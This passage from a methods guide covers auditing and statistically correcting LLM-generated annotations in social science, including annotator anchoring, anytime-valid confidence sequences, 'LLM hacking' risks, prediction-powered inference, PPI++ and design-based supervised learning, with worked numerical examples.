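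Jaidka and Ahmed had also used the same examples to revise the prompt, so they describe the accuracy as an upper bound. The review was useful for improving the prompt because it exposed errors such as Llama labelling a comment as biased when its author was only pointing out someone else's bias. New comments and blind annotators would have given a more trustworthy figure for the final test.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how strongly a model's suggestions can influence annotators. In the experiment, crowd workers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided which of 20 themes applied. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) or Llama 3.1 70B.

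| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts in which people based decisions on data | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its measured performance rose because the people it was tested against had seen its answers. The findings changed too: in the last row, a rare motive for vaccination became one of the most common. The suggestions didn't save time. Some workers may have learned what the themes meant from them, so part of the shift could be real improvement, but auditors can't assume that.

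The size of the effect probably depends on the task. These themes allow several reasonable answers, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do, but people also accept wrong suggestions when a task has one right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. When participants had to supply the right figure for any suggestion they rejected, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. An audit form that lets reviewers accept the LLM's label with one click but requires a written reason for changing it has the same flaw, because correcting a label takes more work than accepting it.

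There is also some evidence that a model's hints don't strongly sway annotators. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, annotators had a kappa of 0.59 when they saw a model's hints and 0.57 on 500 new examples without hints. If the hints had pulled everyone strongly toward the same answers, agreement should have been noticeably higher with them. But the two figures come from different examples, and they measure how well annotators agreed with each other, not how often they followed the model. Hiding the LLM's label until people have recorded theirs takes very little effort, so an audit need not rely on this result.

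### Auditing in batches and stopping early

Researchers often audit in batches and would like to stop once the estimate is precise enough. The usual 95% range isn't valid for this, because its guarantee applies to a single calculation at a sample size fixed in advance. If a researcher recalculates the range after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one of the ten ranges excludes the true value is about 19%, not 5%. Stopping when the result looks best makes the researcher more likely to report one of the ranges that exclude it.

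A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of ranges, updated after every label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Gao, Hu and colleagues construct one for LLM labelling in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (November 2026).

The method works like betting. For each possible prevalence $\mu$, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that $\mu$ is wrong. In a simple version with randomly chosen posts, each human label multiplies the stake by

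$$1 + \beta(y - \mu)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for any other, and $\beta$ is the size of the bet. To test a prevalence of 5% with $\beta = 5$, the gambler multiplies the stake by 5.75 after a hateful post and by 0.75 after a harmless one. If 5% is correct, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1. The chance that a fair game ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it lasts. If the true prevalence is 20%, the stake tends to grow and typically reaches 20 after about 25 posts. The range at any moment consists of all the values whose gamblers haven't reached 20.

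Gao and colleagues add two features that save human labels:

1. The computer gives every new post some chance of a human audit, with a higher chance where past audits suggest that the human label is hard to predict. It weights each audited post by the inverse of its chance, just as the stratified audit weighted posts by 32 or 368.
2. It uses the LLM labels of all posts, audited or not, to make the estimate more precise. If these labels are poor, the range becomes wider but remains valid.

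They tested the method with three low-cost models from 2026: GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The method needed an average of 483 human labels to estimate the average political leaning of news articles to within about 5 points either way, while the best alternative needed 566. For a margin of about 3 points, the numbers were 1,032 and 1,342.

When human labels are used to make an estimate more precise, choosing the posts on which the LLMs disagreed most was markedly worse in simulations than choosing posts at random. Reviewing disagreements may still be worthwhile for finding and fixing wrong labels.

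An always-valid range lets a project stop labelling at any time, but it is wider than an ordinary range calculated once at the end. In a simulation with about 2,000 human labels, the always-valid range was 0.054 wide and the ordinary range was 0.034 wide. A project with a fixed budget and no intention of stopping early is better off with the ordinary range.

The method also assumes that the human labels contain no errors and that the mix of posts doesn't change during the audit. The second assumption would fail for posts collected during a strike or an election campaign, unless the researcher gathers all the posts first and audits them in random order. The published tests cover averages between about 0.5 and 0.62, not the recall of a class that makes up 5% of posts. For rare abuse, a stratified audit whose size is set after a pilot is easier to run and explain.

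### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the audit's results from what the researcher publishes:

- the collection the audit covers, with its dates and number of posts
- the exact configuration, and confirmation that it didn't change after the audit began
- how the researcher defined each stratum, how many posts it contains and how many people audited at random from it
- who the annotators were, how many labelled each post, what they could see, and how well they agreed before anyone settled their disagreements
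- the raw counts of human labels against LLM labels in every stratum
- the weighted prevalence, miss rate and false-alarm rate, each with a 95% range, for the whole collection and for every group that the study compares
- whether the researcher fixed the sample size in advance and, if not, the rule for stopping

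## How label errors change conclusions, and how to correct the estimates

An audit measures how often the labels are wrong. How much those errors matter depends on how researchers use the labels, which is usually to compare groups or periods.

Suppose an LLM labels 2,000 posts about buses from each of two cities, and 20% of the posts in both cities are negative. The LLM misses 20% of the negative posts in both, but its false-alarm rate is 5% in the first city and 10% in the second, perhaps because it misreads the local dialect. By the prevalence formula given earlier, it labels 20% of posts negative in the first city and 24% in the second. A standard test gives p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the researcher reports a difference that doesn't exist, even though 90% of the labels are correct. Labelling ten times as many posts would lower the p-value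 further without correcting the error.

Equal error rates cause the opposite problem, because they shrink every real difference to $1 - m - f$ times its true size, where $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the true shares of negative posts are 20% and 24%, and the LLM has a 30% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate in both cities, the labelled shares are 22.0% and 24.4%. The p-value is 0.07, so a researcher using the usual 0.05 threshold misses a difference that correct labels would have shown clearly.

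Camuffo and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Ludwig and others that labels with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate by any amount if the errors are related to the variables under study. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time.

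### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions on real data. It defines "LLM hacking" as any case where the choice of configuration produces a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks, including stance, ideology and hate speech, from 21 social science datasets. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, the researchers split the texts into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump", and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and treated the human result as correct.

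| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the simple average of the risks for hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, the best model, it was 31%, the average of 26% and 36%. The smallest Llama model was barely better than random guessing.

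These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. But increasing size alone gave diminishing returns, with Llama's risk falling by only 5 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

The 31% also includes cases where the two sets of labels give nearly the same result. For example, if the human labels give p = 0.06 and the LLM's labels give p = 0.04, this counts as a false positive. For hypotheses close to the 0.05 threshold, the risk of a false positive approached 70%, but errors were still common far from the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size was off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the estimate from human labels.

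High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some configurations had an F1 of 93% (averaged across classes, weighted by class size) and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was also unrelated to how well human annotators agreed with each other, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one configuration found a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These high figures are not surprising, because each hypothesis was tested with 18 models and at least five prompts, or 90 or more configurations. Even with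 only the seven best models, at least one configuration produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

Two general features of a prompt, whether it contains examples and how detailed it is, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This means that neither feature makes conclusions reliably safer. It is consistent with the results being easy to manipulate, because rewording a prompt can still change a result. The analysis also controlled for accuracy, so if a good prompt reduces risk by improving the labels, that benefit is attributed to accuracy. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variation in risk, so a researcher can't use them to tell which conclusions are safe.

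### What researchers do about it

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested LLMs on social science labelling or gave advice about it. Eighty-five recommended using LLMs, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those ignored validation. Those that covered it mostly reported simple accuracy measures. The reviewers found only four papers that mentioned that wrong labels could lead to false statistical conclusions. The review shows what advice applied researchers were likely to find, but it doesn't show how often they validate their labels, because it covers papers about the method.

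Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, makes deliberate hacking harder, but a researcher could still try 90 configurations in private and then preregister the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) closes this gap by having researchers commit to a model that doesn't exist yet. In a test, six of seven configurations that had produced a hacked result with an earlier model no longer did so with the first eligible model released afterwards. This protects against picking a lucky configuration, but not against an error that successive models share, such as labelling a dialect as hostile. Detecting and correcting that kind of error takes human labels.

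### Correcting a percentage

Prediction-powered inference combines an LLM's labels for a whole collection with human labels for a random sample of it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and extended the method to many kinds of estimate. For a simple percentage, it is what survey statisticians have long called the difference estimator.

Let $f_i$ be 1 if the LLM labels post $i$ negative and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be the human label in the same form. For any set of posts, the human share equals the LLM's share minus the average difference between the two labels. The researcher knows the LLM's share for all $N$ posts and can estimate the average difference from the $n$ audited ones:

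$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all posts}} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited posts}} (f_i - y_i)$$

The second term is called the rectifier. A random audit measures the LLM's average error without bias, so the estimate is unbiased even if the LLM is biased. This holds only if the researcher didn't use the audited posts to improve the prompt.

In an invented example, an LLM labels 30% of a million posts negative. People label a random 500 of them:

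| | People: negative | People: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM: negative | 20% | 11% | 31% |
| LLM: not negative | 4% | 65% | 69% |
| Total | 24% | 76% | 100% |

In the audit, the LLM's share is 7 points too high (31% against 24%), so the corrected estimate is 30% − 7% = 23%.

The margin of error depends on how much $f_i - y_i$ varies from post to post. The difference is 1 for the 11% of false alarms, −1 for the 4% of misses and 0 for the rest. Its square averages 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15, and subtracting the square of its mean gives a variance of 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.145. The margin is therefore

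$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.145}{500}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 points. The full formula has another term for chance variation in the LLM's overall share, but with a million posts it is negligible. Human labels alone have a variance of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182, which gives 24% with a margin of 3.7 points. The correction is a little more precise because the differences vary less than the human labels themselves do.

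### Tuning the correction

The full correction gives the LLM's labels more influence than they deserve here. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, $\lambda$, that controls how much they count:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{audit}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the human figure alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the full correction.

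This form also shows more clearly what the LLM contributes. It labelled 31% of the audited posts negative but 30% of the whole collection, so the random sample happened to contain slightly too many posts that it labels negative. The human figure of 24% is therefore probably a little too high. In the table, people labelled 20 / 31 = 64.5% of the LLM's negative posts negative, and 4 / 69 = 5.8% of the others. The gap is 58.7 points, so each extra percentage point of LLM-negative posts in the sample raises the human share by about 0.59 points.

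The standard formula for the best weight gives the same number, because it divides the covariance of the human and LLM labels by the variance of the LLM labels:

$$\lambda = \frac{0.20 - 0.24 \times 0.31}{0.31 \times 0.69} = \frac{0.1256}{0.2139} \approx 0.59$$

*PPI++* also divides by $1 + n/N$, which makes no practical difference with a million posts. The tuned estimate is 24% + 0.59 × (30% − 31%) = 23.4%.

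Its precision depends on the correlation $r$ between the two sets of labels. Here

$$r^2 = \frac{0.1256^2}{0.1824 \times 0.2139} \approx 0.40$$

The tuned correction removes that share ($r^2$ = 0.404) of the human labels' variance, which leaves 0.182 × 0.60 = 0.109 and a margin of 2.9 points. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when the collection is much larger than the audit, $r^2$ is also the share of human labels that the method saves. Without the LLM, people would have to label about 840 posts (500 / (1 − 0.404)) to get the same precision.

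| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Human labels needed for that margin without an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM labels alone | 30% | ±0.1 points, ignoring bias | Not applicable |
| Human labels alone | 24% | ±3.7 points | 500 |
| Full correction | 23% | ±3.3 points | 630 |
| Tuned correction | 23.4% | ±2.9 points | 840 |

The LLM's labels alone have by far the smallest margin and the worst estimate.

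The full correction can easily be less precise than human labels alone, because it helps only if the best weight is above one half. If people confirm only 40% of the posts an LLM labels as hate speech and find hate speech in 1% of the rest, the best weight is 0.39 and the full correction widens the margin of error. A project should therefore use the tuned version unless it has very few human labels.

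With very few labels, the weight itself becomes unreliable. *PPI++* promises an estimate never worse than human labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that the promise holds only for large samples. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

before tuning helps. That is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.04 with 500, compared with a correlation of 0.64 in the example. Yes-or-no labels need a different calculation, but the pattern is similar.

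Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and to calculate the margin tends to make the margin too small. The remedy is cross-fitting, in which the researcher splits the audit in half, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. This raises the threshold with 20 labels to 0.35, so it reduces precision somewhat in a very small audit and almost not at all in a large one.

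### Correcting a comparison or a trend

Correcting the overall share doesn't fix a comparison between the two cities, because the LLM makes different errors in each. A researcher could apply the correction separately to each city, but this becomes impractical with many groups, or with a variable such as age. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to a regression, where the researcher estimates how the chance of a label changes with several variables at once:

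1. Draw the audit so that every post has a known chance $\pi_i$ of selection, and have people label it.
2. Use the audited posts to train a model that predicts the human label from the LLM's label and anything else known about the post. Cross-fitting keeps a post's own human label out of its prediction, $\hat{g}_i$.
3. Calculate a corrected value for every post in the collection:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(y_i - \hat{g}_i\right)$$

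Here $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't.

4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

Suppose the model gives a post a 0.3 chance of being hateful, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone audits it. If nobody audits the post, its value is 0.3. If someone does, the formula multiplies the prediction's error by 20.

| Post | Value if not audited (95% chance) | Value if audited (5% chance) | Average |
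|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.3 | 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3 | 1 |
| Not hateful | 0.3 | 0.3 − 20 × 0.3 = −5.7 | 0 |

A value of 14.3 is meaningless as a label for one post, but over repeated audits the values average exactly 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. This would also hold if the prediction were 0.9 or 0.01, so a poor LLM makes the results less precise without biasing them.

The sampling probabilities have to be right. If the post's real chance of an audit were 1 in 10 but the researcher still multiplied by 20, the average for a hateful post would be 1.7. A post that could never enter the audit gets no correction.

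Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. Its estimates consistently had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Its typical error was similar to that of prediction-focused methods, which don't guarantee either property.

### Choosing posts by the LLM's confidence

Since the method allows unequal sampling probabilities, researchers can audit posts with a higher probability where the LLM is more likely to be wrong. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their version confidence-driven inference. Researchers collect the LLM's stated confidence in each label and train a second model on the posts already audited to predict error from that confidence. Posts with a higher predicted error are then more likely to be selected. The final estimate weights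 each audited post by the inverse of its selection probability and adjusts how much the LLM's labels count.

On politeness, stance and bias, this method cut the number of human labels needed by more than 25%. The gain depends on the confidence scores being informative. LLMs can assign high confidence to wrong labels, as MiniMax did on HateCheck, and a confident mistake with a 1 in 100 chance of being audited counts 100 times if it is selected. The estimate stays unbiased, but its range widens. Selecting some texts purely at random limits this widening. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, which included confidence-based sampling, the choice of sampling rule mattered little compared with how the researcher used the human labels.

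### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections move the estimate toward the human labels, including any mistakes that the annotators share with the LLM.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a step to correct errors in the human labels. Two people label every audited post, and an expert then decides the label for a random subset, with a higher chance of selection for posts on which they disagree. The expert's labels are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. The expert must also review some posts on which the annotators agree, to find mistakes that both made.

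In simulations with a true regression coefficient of 1, the standard correction with majority-vote labels gave coefficients 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The majority vote didn't help because the simulated annotators tended to mislabel the same difficult posts. The estimated overall share was within a percentage point of the truth in the same simulations, so an accurate overall share doesn't guarantee that a comparison is right.

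The two-layer correction removed nearly all of the bias, as did a simpler method that uses only the posts the expert reviewed. Keeping the other annotators' labels reduced the typical error by a further 10% to 17%, except in the hardest simulation, where those labels were too poor to help. Chew and Williams found a similar pattern with real crowd labels of personal attacks on Wikipedia. The correction assumes that the expert is right, so it can't remove a bias in the expert's standard.

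### Probabilities instead of labels

An LLM asked for a single label returns "hateful" whether it assigns that category a probability of 51% or 99%. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) instead asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for every category, using news sentences, hate speech and reports of protests.

The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, when comparing hate speech on Twitter and YouTube with hate speech on Reddit using 300 human labels. The learned correction is the version of design-based supervised learning that trains a model to predict the human labels.

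| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| LLM labels, uncorrected | 4.86 | 5.51 | 3.26 |
| LLM probabilities, uncorrected | 4.62 | 5.16 | 3.84 |
| Full correction with labels | 5.99 | 5.67 | 6.25 |
| Full correction with probabilities | 5.78 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Learned correction with labels | 4.86 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| Learned correction with probabilities | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 |

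With ordinary labels, the learned correction did better than human labels alone for all three models, while the full correction did worse, as it does whenever the best weight is below one half. On hate speech, the learned correction's advantage is roughly equivalent to collecting a fifth more human labels.

Using a model's probabilities instead of its final labels improved both kinds of correction in all nine pairings of a model with one of the three datasets. It improved uncorrected estimates in only five. The learned correction improved by only 0.6% to 4.1%, but storing probabilities requires no extra human labels. A researcher who keeps only the final labels can't recover the probabilities later.

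### Separate estimates for groups of annotators

Correcting toward a single human label makes little sense when the researcher wants to study disagreement between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates a separate average for each group of annotators, such as how offensive people over 50 find a set of Reddit comments. Its method, perspective-driven inference, uses a random batch of human ratings to estimate which groups the LLM's ratings are furthest off for, then collects more ratings from people in those groups.

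GPT-5.2's offensiveness ratings were a poor substitute for people's. Ranges calculated from them contained an age group's average rating only 12% of the time, and 13% when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the group. Correcting the estimates raised this to 95%.

Steering ratings toward one group leaves fewer for the others. Compared with random sampling, it reduced the average error for people over 50 from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points on offensiveness and from 13.6 to 11.2 on politeness. But the average error across all three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points on offensiveness and from 6.4 to 7.1 on politeness. The method therefore suits a study that especially needs a good estimate for a group the LLM represents badly. Each of the 20 trials had only about 12 to 26 human ratings from people over 50, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

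### Whether correction is worth it

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways to correct estimates based on LLM labels, using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Without correction, LLM labels gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no real difference, even when the researchers replaced some of them with human labels. Using 100 human labels and no LLM cut this to about 10%. Corrections also reduced false positives, but they raised the share of real differences missed or reversed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using human labels alone gave an overall risk of error of about 20%, lower on average than any method that included an LLM.

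This seems to contradict the gains that Wang and Li and others report, but much of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. The 60 points are relative to uncorrected labels. An uncorrected analysis treats 10,000 LLM labels as if they were 10,000 human labels, so it easily finds differences, whether or not they are real. Any method that accounts for the uncertainty of 100 human labels will find fewer.

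In the study's results, confidence-driven inference kept false positives at the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, compared with 10% for human labels alone. The headline claim that 100 human labels protect against false positives better than sophisticated corrections do is therefore also too strong.

Suppose a researcher has 50 human labels from each of two groups, and the LLM's labels have a squared correlation of 0.40 with them. The chance of detecting a real difference would be roughly:

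| True shares in the two groups | Human labels alone | With the tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 21% | 32% |
| 20% and 40% | 61% | 82% |

The correction helps in both rows, but it still misses the smaller difference about two-thirds of the time. It will therefore look good in a study that measures the size of the errors but bad in one that counts missed effects.

Two other conditions help explain why Baumann and colleagues found so little benefit. Their averages include tasks with poor LLM labels, which add little information, with F1 scores as low as about 0.2. About half of their tasks also had fewer than 2,000 texts, and the comparisons allowed people to label up to 70% of a collection. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the reduction in variance is $r^2$ times the share of the collection that people haven't labelled, so with $r^2 = 0.40$ and 70% labelled, it is only 12%.

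Human labels alone are therefore the better choice for a small collection, for an audit of a few dozen posts, or when the LLM's labels are only weakly related to people's. A tuned or learned correction should do better with several hundred human labels, a much larger collection and a reasonably accurate LLM, which studies of social media usually have. Researchers can run a pilot audit to check the correlation between the LLM's labels and people's before deciding.

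Uncorrected labels are harder to defend because, although they sometimes come closest to the truth, a researcher without human labels can't tell when they do. In Wang and Li's hate speech data, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected labels had a typical error of 3.26 points, well below that of any corrected estimate, because the model's bias happened to be smaller than the random error in 300 human labels. On news sentences, the same model's uncorrected labels had about the same error as human labels alone (12.27 against 12.35), and its uncorrected probabilities had a much larger one (16.80).

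Baumann and colleagues suggest mixing human and LLM labels without correction when missing a real effect would be worse than finding a false one, as in a replication study. But this approach gives false positives in about a third of cases, so a successful replication that used it would be weak evidence that the original effect was real.

### What correction leaves unchanged

Correcting the estimate leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the example of a million posts, the tuned correction lowers the estimated negative share from 30% to 23.4%, but 300,000 posts are still labelled negative. According to the audit, about 35% of those labels (11 in every 31) are wrong, and the correction doesn't identify which ones.

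Correcting the estimates does not change the individual labels, so any use that relies on them one at a time, such as training a classifier, keeps the original errors. A moderator who removes every post labelled hateful will still remove some that are not, and a researcher who quotes a few posts labelled negative may still quote a positive one. Fixing these errors requires improving the labeller or having people check the posts in question.

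Every new figure needs its own correction. Subtracting the same 7 points from each week of a chart would be wrong if the LLM makes more mistakes during a strike. Correcting each week separately would rely on only about 10 audited posts per week if the 500 were spread over a year. The researcher could correct months instead of weeks, fit a trend to the whole year with design-based supervised learning, or audit more posts from the weeks that matter most.
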